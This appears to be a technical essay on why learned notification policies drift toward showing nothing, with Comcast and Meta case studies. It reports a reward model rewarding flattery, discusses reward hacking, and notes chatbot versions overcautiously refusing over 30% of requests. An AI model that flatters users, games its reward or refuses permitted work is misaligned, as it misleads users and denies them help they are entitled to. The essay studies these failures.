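Noise can still produce what looks like collapse in a single training run. A simple model uses the same few numbers for every customer, so if cards happened to do badly in the training data, it may reject them for everyone. But luck should produce models that show cards to everyone about as often as models that show them to no one. Comcast's models varied widely in performance, as noise would cause them to, but their repeated drift towards "no card" under abandonment rewards needs another explanation.

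### Picking the highest estimate

Choosing the highest of several noisy estimates introduces a bias, usually against the null action. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) shows that the option with the highest estimate tends to turn out worse than estimated, even when every estimate is right on average. *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) gives a short proof. The chosen option has the highest estimate, so its estimate is at least as high as the truly best option's, while its true value is no higher. Its overestimate is therefore at least as large as the best option's, which averages zero.

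If three options are equally good and their estimates have a standard deviation of 1, the highest estimate is too high by 0.85 on average. With ten options, the figure is 1.54. Real differences between the options reduce this bias, but by less than the original paper reported. For three options whose true values are one standard deviation apart, Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected the average bias from 0.22 to 0.54.

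The bias is worst for actions with few trials, because their estimates vary most. *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization* (Buckman, Gelada and Bellemare, 2020) gives an extreme example with 1,000 actions. One succeeds 99% of the time and has 10,000 trials in the log. The others succeed 1% of the time and have one trial each. At least one of the bad actions will almost certainly have succeeded on its only trial and so have a perfect average, while the good action will almost certainly have failed at least once. A learner that picks the action with the highest average will therefore nearly always pick a bad one.

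In most notification logs, the null action has the most trials. Suppose the support app has five cards, none of which has any effect, and has tried each 300 times in some situation. It has so much data on showing nothing that its estimate for that action is almost exact. The null action has the highest estimate only if all five cards happen to score below it, which has a probability of 1 in 32. On average, the best-looking card will appear to raise the share of users who stay by 3.3 percentage points. A learner that picks the highest estimate would therefore show far too many cards. The bias favours the null action only in a product that has rarely tried showing nothing.

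### Shrinkage and the cost of acting

The usual remedy for the optimizer's curse, which Smith and Winkler recommend, is to combine each estimate with a prior expectation, so that a surprising result from little data counts for less. Statisticians call this *shrinkage*. In *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues, 2026), a team at Meta applies it to experiments on product changes, which tend to overestimate the benefits of the changes that look good enough to launch.

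In the simplest version, the learner assumes that action effects vary around zero with variance τ, and multiplies each raw estimate by

τ/(τ + s²)

where s² is the estimate's sampling variance. Suppose the effects of cards have a standard deviation of 2 points across situations, so τ = 0.02² = 0.0004. With 300 sessions per arm, s² = 0.04² = 0.0016, and the shrinkage factor is 0.0004/0.002 = 0.2. A card with a true benefit of 3 points will, on average, get a shrunken estimate of 0.6 points.

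This alone does not favour inaction, because 0.6 is still positive. But suppose the team subtracts 1 point for each interruption, so a card is worthwhile only if it raises the share who stay by more than 1 point. The card's true net effect is a gain of 2 points, but the learner's estimate is a loss of 0.4, so it chooses the null action.

The amount of data determines how often this happens. If true effects follow a bell curve, the learner's action rate across situations is as follows:

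| Sessions per arm | Shrinkage factor | Raw estimate needed to show the card | Action rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.024 | 41 points | 0.07% |
| 300 | 0.20 | 5 points | 13% |
| 3,000 | 0.71 | 1.4 points | 28% |
| Unlimited | 1 | 1 point | 31% |

Noise favours inaction when combined with shrinkage and a penalty for acting. The noisier the data, the more shrinkage pulls every estimate toward zero, so the learner ends up choosing whatever would be best if cards had no effect. When acting carries a penalty, that is the null action. If doing nothing carried the penalty instead, the same shrinkage would lead the learner to act almost everywhere.

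The policy in the first row has collapsed, but if the assumed spread of effects is right, no other rule for a single decision would achieve a higher average reward with data from 30 sessions per arm. A team that can collect more data should still show some cards, because what it learns will improve later decisions.

Using the fixed factor is a mistake if the assumed spread is too narrow. If card effects really had a standard deviation of 10 points, the correct factor at 300 sessions per arm would be 0.86. Mudd and colleagues estimate the spread from past experiments and shrink very large estimates less. With the figures above, their formula would reduce a 20-point estimate to about 17 points, whereas the fixed factor would reduce it to 4. Their formula would still reduce the 3-point card's estimate to 0.5.

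Few people building a notification policy write down a prior, but ordinary training settings can have the same effect. Many teams penalise large weights to prevent overfitting, and this penalty pulls the estimated action effect towards zero if the model represents that effect separately from the baseline.

### Pessimistic learning

*Pessimism* is a stricter defence against the optimizer's curse. The learner scores each action by a low but plausible value instead of its average, then picks the action with the highest score. The Yahoo news algorithm instead scored articles by a high but plausible value, so that it would try uncertain ones and learn from the clicks. *Pessimistic Off-Policy Optimization for Learning to Rank* (2022) explains that optimism suits learners that can gather more data, whereas a learner working from a fixed log gets only one attempt.

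Suppose that, for one situation, the log contains 100,000 sessions without a card, in which 60% of customers stayed, and 300 with a card, in which 63% stayed. The standard errors are about 0.15 and 2.8 points. If the learner subtracts two standard errors from each average, the null action scores 59.7% and the card 57.4%. At the same success rate, the card would need about 850 sessions to score higher than the null action. Nothing in this example penalises acting itself, and the null action scores higher only because the log contains so many more examples of it. Subtracting the same amount from every option would not change their ranking, as Buckman and colleagues point out.

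They say their approach extends *counterfactual risk minimization*, which Swaminathan and Joachims proposed for bandit logs in 2015. That method scores a policy by its estimated reward minus a penalty for the variance of the estimate. To estimate a new policy's reward, it gives extra weight to logged sessions with actions that the logging policy rarely took but the new policy would take often. If the logging policy seldom showed any cards, the estimate for a policy that shows many depends on a few heavily weighted sessions, so its variance is high and the penalty is large. A policy that mostly repeats the logged choices gets a small penalty.

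There is a good mathematical case for this caution. Buckman and colleagues prove that underestimating actions does little harm as long as at least one good action keeps a fair score, while a single large overestimate can cause a bad choice. *On the Opportunities and Challenges of Offline Reinforcement Learning for Recommender Systems* (2023) reports that pessimism consistently reduced disappointment in Jeunen and Goethals' experiments and could significantly raise click-through rates. But a recommender has to show something, so caution can only steer it towards a more familiar item. When a null action is available, showing nothing is often the most familiar option.

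Some pessimistic methods penalise a policy for departing from the logged behaviour, no matter how much data there is on the alternative. Buckman and colleagues show that these methods may never find the best policy, even with unlimited data. If the logging policy rarely showed cards, such a method could keep the action rate low however many sessions the team collected.

Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) found in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* that pessimism can matter more than the reward. They trained around 16,000 policies from recorded data, many of them with rewards that were all zero, random, or the negative of the true reward. In one task, a simulated one-legged robot had to hop forward without falling. Policies trained on these wrong rewards often did better than the policy that produced the recordings, and sometimes better than policies trained on the true reward.

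The reason was a helpful bias in the data. The recordings stopped when the robot fell, so the long ones came from robots that had stayed upright. A pessimistic learner avoids situations that the data do not cover, so here it learned not to fall. The recordings of a running robot all had the same length and lacked this bias, and policies trained on them with wrong rewards mostly did no better than the recorded behaviour.

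For the help card, the bias in the data could easily be harmful. Suppose the log has 9,900 sessions without a card and 100 with one, and every reward is zero. A common penalty is proportional to 1/√n, where n is the number of times the action appears in the log for that situation. The penalty for showing the card is then about ten times the penalty for not showing it, so the policy collapses to never showing the card, without having learned anything from customers. Li, Misra and colleagues warn that with a harmful bias, even the right reward may not lead to the right behaviour.

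They recommend training on wrong rewards to find out how much of a policy's performance comes from the data's bias. A team with a collapsed policy could similarly train on rewards of zero. If the action rate is just as low afterward, customers' reactions to the cards are probably not the cause.

Pessimism makes sense when a wrong action could do serious harm, doing nothing is safe, and the team cannot run a small trial first. A program that suggests changing a patient's medication should need strong evidence. The case for pessimism is much weaker for a help card, which takes up a few seconds of an uninterested customer's time and gives the team useful data. The team can also adjust how cautious it is. *Towards Optimal Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) looks for the least conservative estimate that keeps disappointment below a chosen limit.

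Explicit pessimism probably did not cause the collapse in Comcast's comparison of training methods, because none of the three formulas that Rome and colleagues give subtracts anything for uncertainty.

### When few customers need help

In the invented app, a card adds 10 points for the 20% of customers with modem errors and subtracts 2 points for everyone else. Its average effect is +0.4 points, so a learner that had to treat every customer the same would show everyone the card. If fewer than one in six customers had modem errors, the average would be negative and the learner would do nothing. At 10%, for example, the average would be −0.8 points.

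A learner can treat customers differently only if its data about them differ, and when few people need help, even a fairly good warning sign may not be enough to justify showing a card. Suppose 2% of customers need help, and an error message appears for 80% of them and for 10% of everyone else. Among 10,000 customers, the message appears for 160 who need help and 980 who do not. Only 14% of the customers who get the message need help, which is less than one in six, so showing them all a card would do more harm than good.

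The best policy with this information never shows a card, although 200 customers would benefit from one. More sessions would only confirm that this policy is best. A more accurate warning sign would change it, because halving the false alarms would raise the share of flagged customers who need help from 14% to 25%.

Comcast had some trouble of this kind, although Rome and colleagues do not say how rare the need for troubleshooting was. Adding sessions from their random policy to the training data did not improve the model, and they suspect that too few of those customers needed troubleshooting. The need was also higher on the web chat than on other channels. Because the exploration policies ignored the channel, the training data contained too many unwanted cards from channels where troubleshooting was rare. The models improved once they could adjust each action's predicted reward for the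 channel.

A low base rate also makes shrinkage suppress more cards. The learner should shrink its estimates towards the average effect across situations, and that average is negative if most customers do not want a card. With an average of −1 point and the earlier factor of 0.2, a raw estimate of +3 points becomes 0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × 3 = −0.2 points. The learner then chooses the null action even if there is no separate penalty for interruptions.

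### Is collapse a kind of reward hacking?

*Reward hacking* usually means that a policy earns a high proxy reward but does badly at the real goal. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines it relative to a *base policy*, such as the system already in use. The proxy must correlate with the true reward under the base policy, and hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy. For example, average speed is a reasonable proxy for good traffic flow when people drive normally. But in a traffic simulator, self-driving cars trained to maximise average speed blocked the on-ramps, which kept highway traffic fast and left other drivers stuck.

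If the base policy already places cards well, a policy that collapses and stops showing them does worse at the real goal, as the traffic policy did. It also fails on its proxy, abandonment, whereas the traffic policy got the high average speed it was trained for. Comcast's withholding experiment found that well-placed cards reduced abandonment, so a policy that minimised abandonment would show them.

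The answer changes if the reward itself favours the null action, as it did when the invented app gave −1 for an ignored card. The collapsed policy then earns the highest available proxy reward, and it counts as hacking if it does worse than the base policy. If the base policy never showed cards, collapse cannot count as hacking, because the new policy does no worse. A team can tell failed optimisation from hacking by measuring the proxy in a live test, because a policy that has hacked its reward should score well on the proxy.

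Laidlaw and colleagues propose a penalty for departing from the base policy as a remedy, but it could make collapse harder to undo. If the base policy has already collapsed, the penalty mostly discourages recovery. The penalty is the square root of the χ² divergence, which grows quickly when the new policy often does something that the base policy rarely did. If the action rate is the same in every situation, raising it from 1% to 20% incurs about four times the penalty of lowering it from 20% to 1%.

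*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) classifies errors in a proxy reward by their effect on policy-gradient training. An error is *harmful* if it slows or reverses progress on the true reward, *benign* if it makes almost no difference, and *beneficial* if it speeds progress up. A wrong reward for an answer that the model almost never gives is usually benign. A middling reward for a poor answer can be harmful if the model already gives that answer often, because the model may settle on it and take a very long time to find a better one.

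They tested this by training a small language model, Qwen3-1.7B, to follow two instructions in the same response. One such instruction was to start the response with a verb. One version of the reward gave half credit for following either instruction, while an all-or-nothing version gave credit only for following both. When one instruction was much easier than the other, the model sometimes learned only the easy one with half credit but learned both with the all-or-nothing reward. In some other cases, half credit worked where the all-or-nothing reward failed.

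The null action can play the same role as the easy instruction. Most customers stay anyway, so it earns a decent reward, and a new policy may choose it often before learning where cards do better. Scoring it too low might then help. This fits the Comcast comparison fairly well, because policy gradient was the method whose model almost stopped showing cards.

But Shang and colleagues prove that training can stall in this way even when the reward is entirely correct. Their proof assumes that the learner has exact information about expected rewards, so noise plays no part. Shrinkage, pessimism and low base rates can also produce inaction under a correct reward. None of these cases involves a reward error to classify, so a team that looked only for a flaw in its proxy would not find the cause.

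## Reward models that learn the situation instead of the action

A reward model can predict outcomes well and still recommend the wrong action, because most of what it can predict about customers doesn't depend on whether they see the card. Suppose, in a new example, that 1,000 people open the support app and 200 of them have a faulty connection. The logging policy is fairly good at detecting faults, and shows a card to 160 of those 200 customers and to 40 of the other 800. The card cuts abandonment from 60% to 50% among customers with a fault, but has no effect on the rest, 30% of whom leave either way.

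| Customers | Saw a card | Of these, left | Saw no card | Of these, left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fault | 160 | 80 (50%) | 40 | 24 (60%) |
| No fault | 40 | 12 (30%) | 760 | 228 (30%) |
| All | 200 | 92 (46%) | 800 | 252 (31.5%) |

Cards reduce abandonment by an average of 8 points among the customers who see them, but a model that ignores faults can use only the bottom row, so it learns that cards raise abandonment by 14.5 points. The customers who saw a card were more likely to leave anyway. Without the card, 54% of them would have left, compared with 31.5% of the others. The card's benefit reduces that 22.5-point gap to the 14.5 points that the model attributes to the card.

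A policy that trusts this model never shows a card. Abandonment then rises to 36%, from 34.4% under the policy that produced the log.

The better the logging policy targets customers with a fault, the more misleading the log becomes. If the policy had chosen customers at random, abandonment in the log would be about 34% with a card and 36% without. If it had chosen exactly the 200 customers with a fault, abandonment would be 50% with a card and 30% without. No analysis of that second log could recover the card's effect, because every customer with a fault got a card.

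Giving the model the fault as an input helps, but a linear model also needs a term for the combination of fault and card to learn that the card helps only customers with a fault. With only one term for each, a least-squares fit would estimate that the card lowers abandonment by 4.6 points for everyone, a compromise between the true effects of 10 points for customers with a fault and zero for the rest.

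The log may also record only some of the faults. Suppose the logging policy used a line test whose results nobody saved, and the log contains only an error flag that catches half of the faults. Among the 100 flagged customers, the comparison correctly shows a 10-point benefit. Among the other 900, cards still appear to raise abandonment by 12.6 points. The trained policy would therefore withhold cards from half of the people they could help.

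### Accurate predictions can hide the error

In the same log, whether a customer has a fault explains 3.4% of the variation in who leaves. The card's effect on customers with faults explains only another 0.14%. A model that records faults but ignores the card therefore captures 96% of the explainable variation, and an engineer who tested its predictions on new sessions would notice almost nothing wrong. But it predicts the same outcome with and without a card, so even a tiny penalty for interrupting people makes the null action score highest every time.

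*Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022) found a similar problem in simulated control tasks. The reward models did well on held-out data, but policies trained to maximise the learned rewards did badly at the real tasks. The learned rewards still rated these policies above ones trained on the true reward, so they could not have revealed the failure. In several tasks, more data did not help. HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, was an exception. Its true reward depends almost entirely on forward speed, which the reward model received directly as an input, and the model failed badly only with the smallest dataset.

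Using different features to predict the reward for each action can also distort the comparison between actions. Comcast's original model used TV features to predict the reward for no card but not for the internet card. Suppose a TV fault makes customers more likely to leave whatever the app shows. The model can lower its prediction for no card, but it has no direct way to lower its prediction for the internet card. The internet card then looks better than it should for customers with TV faults. A cause that affects every action equally cancels out of the comparison only if the model can include it in the prediction for every action.

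### Comcast's channels

The original Comcast model also ignored the channel, which could be the web, a phone app, text messages or the customer's television box. Rome and colleagues found that the likelihood of accepting a card varied by channel, and they struggled to improve their models until they accounted for this.

The problem came from averaging different groups together when unwanted cards from channels with little troubleshooting made up too much of the training data. This was probably not confounding in the strict sense, because the exploration policies ignored the channel when deciding who saw a card.

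This could suppress a useful card. Suppose, for example, that a modem error appears in 1,000 web sessions and 4,000 sessions on other channels, and the exploration policy shows a card in a random half of each group. On the web, 30% of customers who see the card click it, and elsewhere 5% do. A model without the channel as an input predicts a click rate of 10% for everyone. If the team has set the rewards so that a card is worth showing only above 20%, the model never shows the card, even to web customers, whose click rate is well above that threshold.

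Comcast's solution was to give each channel its own *bias term* for each action, a fixed amount that the model adds to that action's score. The model received the channel as five inputs, one set to 1 and the others to 0, and a linear layer turned them into three bias terms, for the internet card, the TV card and no card. Rome and colleagues compare this to a fixed-effects model in statistics, which gives each population its own starting level. The web chat's bias term for the internet card was positive, while channels with less internet troubleshooting had negative ones. The bias terms had to differ between actions, since adding the same amount to all three scores would not have changed their ranking.

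Rome and colleagues added the channel by freezing the weights the model had already learned and training only the new ones. With five channels and three actions, the new layer needed just 15 connection weights, which suited a team with little data. But this simple design makes the same adjustment whatever the telemetry contains, so the bias terms could not capture a case where a particular error meant trouble for web users but not for people using their television box. Rome and colleagues do not report how much the channel feature alone improved the models.

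### Thumbs-ups and replies at Meta

A conversation contains far more information than a list of modem errors, and much of it has no bearing on whether the latest response was good. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of the language model behind Meta's AI characters, which people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The main reward model learned from trained annotators' comparisons of pairs of responses. The team also trained models to predict whether users would, for example, continue the conversation within ten minutes or give the response a thumbs-up.

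In a small study, these two models largely agreed with the annotator-based model about which versions were better. But they gave too much weight to signs that the user had been satisfied in earlier turns. The ratio of positive to negative feedback also varied widely between kinds of conversation, such as romantic role-play and image generation, so a model could predict feedback by recognising the kind of conversation without judging the response.

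This does less harm when the task is to compare several responses to the same message, because all the candidates share the same history. If the model gives a higher score for a cheerful user or a popular topic, it raises every candidate's score by the same amount. But a response can itself imitate the situations in which users give good ratings. Nie and colleagues found that users typically gave a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where flattery and phrases such as "have a good night" are common. The resulting model reproduced the excessive flattery ChatGPT was already known for. A policy trained to maximise that model's score could learn to flatter people at any point in a conversation.

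The thumbs-up model also undervalued clarifying questions. Users often gave no reaction to these but gave a thumbs-up to the concrete answer that followed, so the model scored wordy answers higher than questions. Training on it would discourage clarifying questions, whereas Composer's early reward led that coding agent to ask too many.

Meta also confused the situation with the response when choosing training prompts. The team wanted prompts that its chatbot handled badly, and a standard method is to pick those whose responses get the lowest average scores. But the annotator-based reward model gave systematically lower scores in longer conversations, so this method selected four times too many role-play and romantic prompts. The team switched to prompts where several responses to the same message received very different scores. The baseline b(x) in the outcome equation can account for most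 of a prompt's average score, but it is the same for every response to that prompt, so it can't explain the differences between them.

Correcting the reward model does not remove every bias that comes from the situation. When Nie and colleagues deleted all emojis from the text before scoring it, the average number of emojis per response still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps. They attribute the increase to the chatbot copying the style of earlier messages.

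Meta kept the continuation and thumbs-up models, but only as extra scores for ranking candidate responses, and used the top-ranked responses as training examples. It did not use reinforcement learning to maximise the scores directly. Ranking is safer because it can only select from responses that existing models already produce, while reinforcement learning can keep pushing the policy towards whatever the reward model overrates.

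A failed release contributed to this decision. In the seven-day test of version 12, *engagement depth*, which measures how much people used the characters if they used them at all, fell by 2.9%. *Engagement breadth*, which measures how regularly people used them, rose by only 0.05%. Yet a reward model had scored the new version's responses higher than the old version's 70.7% of the time on messages from real users, above the usual 50–65%, and 43.7% of the time on internal test conversations.

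Those win rates came from models trained on annotators' preferences, so version 12 provides little evidence about thumbs-up prediction in particular. Nie and colleagues diagnose over-optimisation, in which training pushed the chatbot towards responses that the reward model could not judge reliably. Version 12 did not collapse into inaction, since it still answered its users and its emoji use rose sharply. Versions 5 and 6 came closest to inaction, wrongly refusing more than 30% of requests in internal tests, but overcautious safety training seems to have caused those refusals.

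Meta now aims for a win rate of about 60% and treats anything above 65% as a warning. The three later versions stayed within this limit, and engagement recovered. Version 14 raised breadth by 8.8% and depth by 11.2%.

### Correcting for errors and silence

Researchers have also tried to correct the reward model itself. Wang, Pan and colleagues, in *CausalRM*, deal with two problems in feedback such as clicks, copies and upvotes. Some of it is mistaken, and users mostly give it on responses they feel strongly about. (A different method, in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, is also called CausalRM. It tackles shortcuts in the response itself, such as length or agreeing with the user.)

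To handle the mistakes, Wang and colleagues use a *noise-aware loss*, a training formula that includes a model of how errors arise. They prove that it is equivalent to the loss from error-free feedback. To see how such a correction can work, suppose users accidentally upvote 10% of the responses they dislike and downvote 20% of those they like. The share of upvotes is then 10% plus 70% of the share of responses that users like. If 45% of votes are upvotes, users like 50% of the responses. But this calculation requires both error rates, which generally can't be determined from the votes alone.

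To handle the uneven feedback, CausalRM weights each training example based on the probability that a user would give feedback on that response. Wang and colleagues call this probability a propensity, although it describes the user's decision, not the logging policy's.

Suppose users like 60% of an assistant's 1,000 coding answers and 90% of its 1,000 casual replies. They vote on half of the coding answers but only 5% of the casual replies. About 63% of the 550 votes are positive, although users like 75% of the responses. Counting each vote on a coding answer twice and each vote on a casual reply 20 times gives the correct 75%.

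This works only if, among similar responses, the users who vote have the same opinions as those who don't. Suppose users like 90% of casual replies, but vote on 2% of the ones they like and 10% of the ones they dislike. Only 64% of the votes on casual replies will then be positive. Weighting by type of response cannot fix this, because every casual reply gets the same weight. This is a serious problem for CausalRM because, according to Wang and colleagues, strong feelings prompt people to give feedback. The weights can account for those feelings only as far as the recorded text reveals them.

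Wang and colleagues report that their method improved language models by 49.2% on WildGuardMix and 32.7% on HarmBench, two safety benchmarks.

ImplicitRM, the method in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, assumes that a user copies a response only if they like it and are inclined to act on that. These two conditions give four possible groups. A copied response belongs to the group where both conditions are true, while an uncopied one could belong to any of the other three.

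ImplicitRM trains one network to estimate the probability that the user likes a response and another to estimate the probability that the user is inclined to act. Suppose the first network estimates an 80% chance that the user likes a response. In factual question-answering, where the chance that the user is inclined to act might be 90%, there is still a 29% chance that the user liked a response they didn't copy. In casual conversation, where the chance that the user is inclined to act might be 30%, that figure is 74%. These updated probabilities become the training targets for the first network. The second network gets similar targets for whether the user was inclined to act, and the cycle repeats.

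The experiments used three datasets of rated responses. The researchers hid the ratings from the learner, simulated which responses users would copy, and tested the learner's predictions against the real ratings. The table gives R², the share of variation in the ratings that each method's predictions explained.

| Dataset | Treating every uncopied response as disliked | Best competing method | ImplicitRM |
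|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer | 0.12 | 0.28 | 0.31 |
| UltraFeedback | 0.15 | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.55 | 0.75 | 0.79 |

The largest gain comes from not treating silence as dislike, a mistake the best competing methods also avoid. This matters more when feedback is rarer. On UltraFeedback, ImplicitRM beat the simplest method by about 0.65 when users acted on only 10% of the responses they liked, but by 0.10 when they acted on 90%. Estimating a separate chance of user action for each response also helped. Without that step, R² on PKU-SafeRLHF fell from 0.79 to 0.65.

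The reward models were then used to train language models. With ImplicitRM, a version of Qwen2.5 with 7 billion parameters scored 0.93 on HarmBench, compared with 0.84 for the simplest method. Its score on WildGuardMix rose by 15.3%. These percentage gains are smaller than CausalRM's, but a baseline of 0.84 on HarmBench leaves little room for improvement. Both tests measure safety, so a language model that refused every request could also do well.

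The proof that ImplicitRM is unbiased assumes that it has estimated the probabilities of the four groups correctly. This is a strong assumption, because the log shows only how often users both like a response and act on it. If users copy a response 24% of the time, 80% may like it and 30% of those copy it, or 30% may like it and 80% of those copy it. Both explanations fit the log equally well, so which one the model learns depends on something else, such as the design of the networks or their initial weights.

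The simulation also made the chance of acting depend on the true rating, whereas the motivating examples are about different kinds of conversation. ImplicitRM assumes that every copy signals approval. The paper acknowledges that misclicks break this assumption. A user who copies a wrong answer to complain about it would break it too.

For the help card, a method like ImplicitRM could correct a reward that counts every ignored card as a failure, since some customers who ignore a card do not mind it. But it would not fix the model in the 1,000-customer example, because that log records whether each customer stayed or left, so no feedback is missing. Cards would still appear to raise abandonment, because the logging policy showed them to customers who were already likely to leave. Copies and upvotes also do not measure the value of the null action, since users cannot copy or upvote a response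 that the system never showed.

### When users choose the prompt and the model

Preference data can be confounded even when everyone gives feedback, because a user's aims influence both what they ask and how they judge the answer. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (2025) analyses this problem. For example, if most people who ask medical questions want cautious answers, a reward model may learn to reward caution whenever the topic is medical. It will then underrate direct answers for a doctor who wants them.

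In the paper's experiments, naive reward models failed under this kind of confounding. The experiments also show that causal representation learning, which tries to separate what drives a preference from what merely accompanies it, can make reward models more robust. The paper recommends intervening during data collection so that factors that usually occur together sometimes occur separately.

Users often choose the model as well. Jin and Syrgkanis (2026), in *The Partial Testimony of Logs*, give the example of a reader who likes concise prose, picks a language model known for it, and rates the result highly. The ratings then partly reflect who chose each model. Their solution separates what a model would write from how users would score it:

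q(x, a) = the average of r(x, m) over the outputs m that model a writes for prompt x

Here q(x, a) is the value of using model a for prompt x, and r(x, m) is the average score that output m receives in a small experiment that assigns models to users at random. A team can rerun each model on saved prompts to see what it would write. This introduces no bias as long as the output depends only on the prompt and chance.

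Jin and Syrgkanis prove that the experiment and the reruns together are enough to compare the models fairly. The large usage log doesn't make the comparison more valid, but it can make the estimates more precise. For instance, a team can train a reward model on the log and then use the experiment to correct its errors. Jin and Syrgkanis tested six ways of combining the data, including some that ignored one source, and none was best in every setting.

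The proof covers only single exchanges. In a longer conversation, the user's unrecorded mood or aims can affect later messages and therefore the model's later outputs. The experiment must also include the kinds of output the team wants to score, because it provides no evidence about other kinds.

The team already knows what a help card says, so it needs no reruns, only the experiment in which the app shows or withholds the card at random. With the figures from the 1,000-customer example, the sample-size formula gives about 400 customers with a fault in each arm. If a fifth of customers have a fault, about 4,000 sessions would be enough to detect the benefit that can't be seen in the original log.

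## How training gets stuck on the null action

A learner that chooses its own actions may stop showing cards before it has enough data to estimate their effects, whereas an experiment that keeps showing them at random will eventually collect enough.

Suppose 40% of customers abandon the support app, showing a card would lower that by 2 points, and the app begins with 100 sessions with the card and 100 without. The difference between the two averages has a standard error of 6.9 points, so the card looks harmful about 39% of the time. A *greedy* learner, one that always takes the action with the higher estimate, then stops showing the card. It records no more sessions with the card, so it can't correct the estimate. A card that raises abandonment by 2 points would look helpful about as often, but the app would keep showing it, and data from new sessions would correct the estimate.

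In *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, Denrell and March (2001) called this the *hot stove effect*, after Mark Twain's cat, which sat on a hot stove and then would not sit on a cold one either. They argued that it can make people and organisations look averse to risk and novelty when they are only repeating what has worked. Learning more slowly or less precisely weakens the effect, but it also means sticking with bad options longer.

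The learner is biased against the card only if it starts with a reliable estimate of outcomes without one. If the two options are equally good but the group without a card does worse by chance in the first 100 sessions per group, a greedy learner will show everyone the card and never collect the data that would correct its estimate. Most products have a long record from before the feature existed, so this mistake is less likely than wrongly dropping the card.

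Suppose the app knows that exactly 60% of customers stay when it shows no card. It tries the card in 100 sessions, then rechecks the card's average after every further session and drops the card if the average falls below 60%. If the card's true rate is 62%, about a third of learners using this rule drop it after the first 100 sessions, and about another third drop it later, during an unlucky run. So about two-thirds stop showing a card that works. If the initial trial lasts 1,000 sessions instead, just under a fifth drop it. If the card's true rate is 58%, all of them eventually drop it.

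Denrell (2024), in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, proves that the bias remains even when a bad first impression only reduces later sampling rather than stopping it. Suppose the app follows its first 100 card sessions with 1,000 more if the card looks better than doing nothing, but only 10 more if it looks worse. The first 100 sessions then make up 9% of the final average if the card looked better, and 91% if it looked worse. By Denrell's formula, the card's 2-point benefit is then estimated at about half a point on average.

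Here, noisier outcomes produce a larger bias against the card, because noise makes first impressions more extreme in both directions, but later data dilute mainly the good ones. Careful statistics only partly correct this. Denrell shows that ideal Bayesian learners have correct beliefs on average, yet more than half of them still underestimate the option.

A greedy learner can escape if its data on one action reveal something about the other. Slivkins, Xu and Zuo (2025), in *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits*, call a false account of the rewards a *decoy* if it makes a worse action look best and correctly predicts what that action earns. For the app, "60% stay without a card and 55% with one" is a decoy, and sessions without a card give no evidence against it. They prove that whenever a decoy exists, a greedy learner can get stuck on it forever, although the probability may be very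 small. They also find that greedy learning succeeds in linear contextual problems if the *situations* are varied enough, and may fail if they are not. Varied situations can help because a linear model that still shows cards to some customers keeps learning about the weights it uses for the others.

More starting data does not always solve the problem. *Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes* (2026) cites proofs that simple greedy learners fail with substantial probability even when they have many initial samples or a modest amount of optimism.

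The explanations above concern learners whose actions affect the data they later train on. Comcast's three training methods all learned from the same fixed log, so a learner no longer sampling some actions cannot explain why only one of the methods collapsed.

### How unrelated rewards weaken the gradient

A policy-gradient learner does not switch abruptly to the action with the higher estimate. It shows the card with some probability p and adjusts p gradually. It stores p as a *logit* v, with p = 1/(1 + e^(−v)), so a logit of 0 means 50% and a logit of −4.6 means 1%. After each session, it changes v by a small step size multiplied by

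(a − p)(Y − r̄)

where a is 1 for a card and 0 for none, Y is the reward, and r̄ is the average reward. If a customer sees the card and stays, v rises. If a customer sees the card and leaves, v falls. Without a card, the signs reverse.

When a card appears, which happens with probability p, the change averages (1 − p) times the expected reward with a card. When no card appears, which happens with probability 1 − p, it averages −p times the expected reward without one. Weighting each case by its probability and adding them gives an average change of p(1 − p)·t, where t is the action effect. The learner therefore moves in the right direction on average, but each step depends mostly on why that particular customer stayed or left.

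In *Optimizing Agent Behavior over Long Time Scales by Transporting Value*, Hung, Lillicrap and colleagues (2018) worked out how much unrelated rewards harm learning. In one of their tasks, a simulated agent can look for a coloured square in a maze. It then spends 30 seconds collecting apples, which earn points, before earning 10 points if it picks the matching colour from four. The apples have nothing to do with the search, but training includes their points in the total reward it credits to the search.

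Let g be the change that would make the agent's search actions more likely. The training update is g × (apple points + matching points). Hung and colleagues measure the points relative to their average. Because the apples do not depend on the search, g × apple points averages zero, and the expected update is the same as it would be without apples. But the square of that term does not average zero. It adds the variance of the apple points, multiplied by the variance of g, to the noise:

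signal-to-noise ratio ≈ S/(V·C + N)

S is the squared length of the expected update, V is the variance of the apple points, C is the variance of g, and N is the noise that would exist without apples. When V is large, doubling it halves the ratio. Averaging over twice as many episodes doubles the ratio, so a team can compensate for a larger V by collecting more data, up to a point.

The experimental results matched the formula. Agents that gave enough weight to distant rewards learned the task when apples earned no points, but learned it more slowly when apples earned one point each and the number of apples varied. When Hung and colleagues raised the variance of the apple points without changing their average, performance collapsed.

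In the support app, billing questions and doorbells play the part of the apples. With a yes-or-no choice, the signal-to-noise ratio of one session is about p(1 − p)t²/σ², where σ² is the variance of the outcome. For a 2-point effect and 40% abandonment, the learner needs this many sessions before signal and noise are equal:

| Probability of showing the card | Sessions needed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2,400 |
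| 10% | 6,700 |
| 1% | 61,000 |
| 0.1% | 601,000 |

A policy that almost never shows the card learns about it 250 times more slowly than one that shows it half the time. The same is true of a policy that almost always shows it, because p(1 − p) is symmetric. Weak gradients therefore explain why a policy stays near the null action, but not why it moved there.

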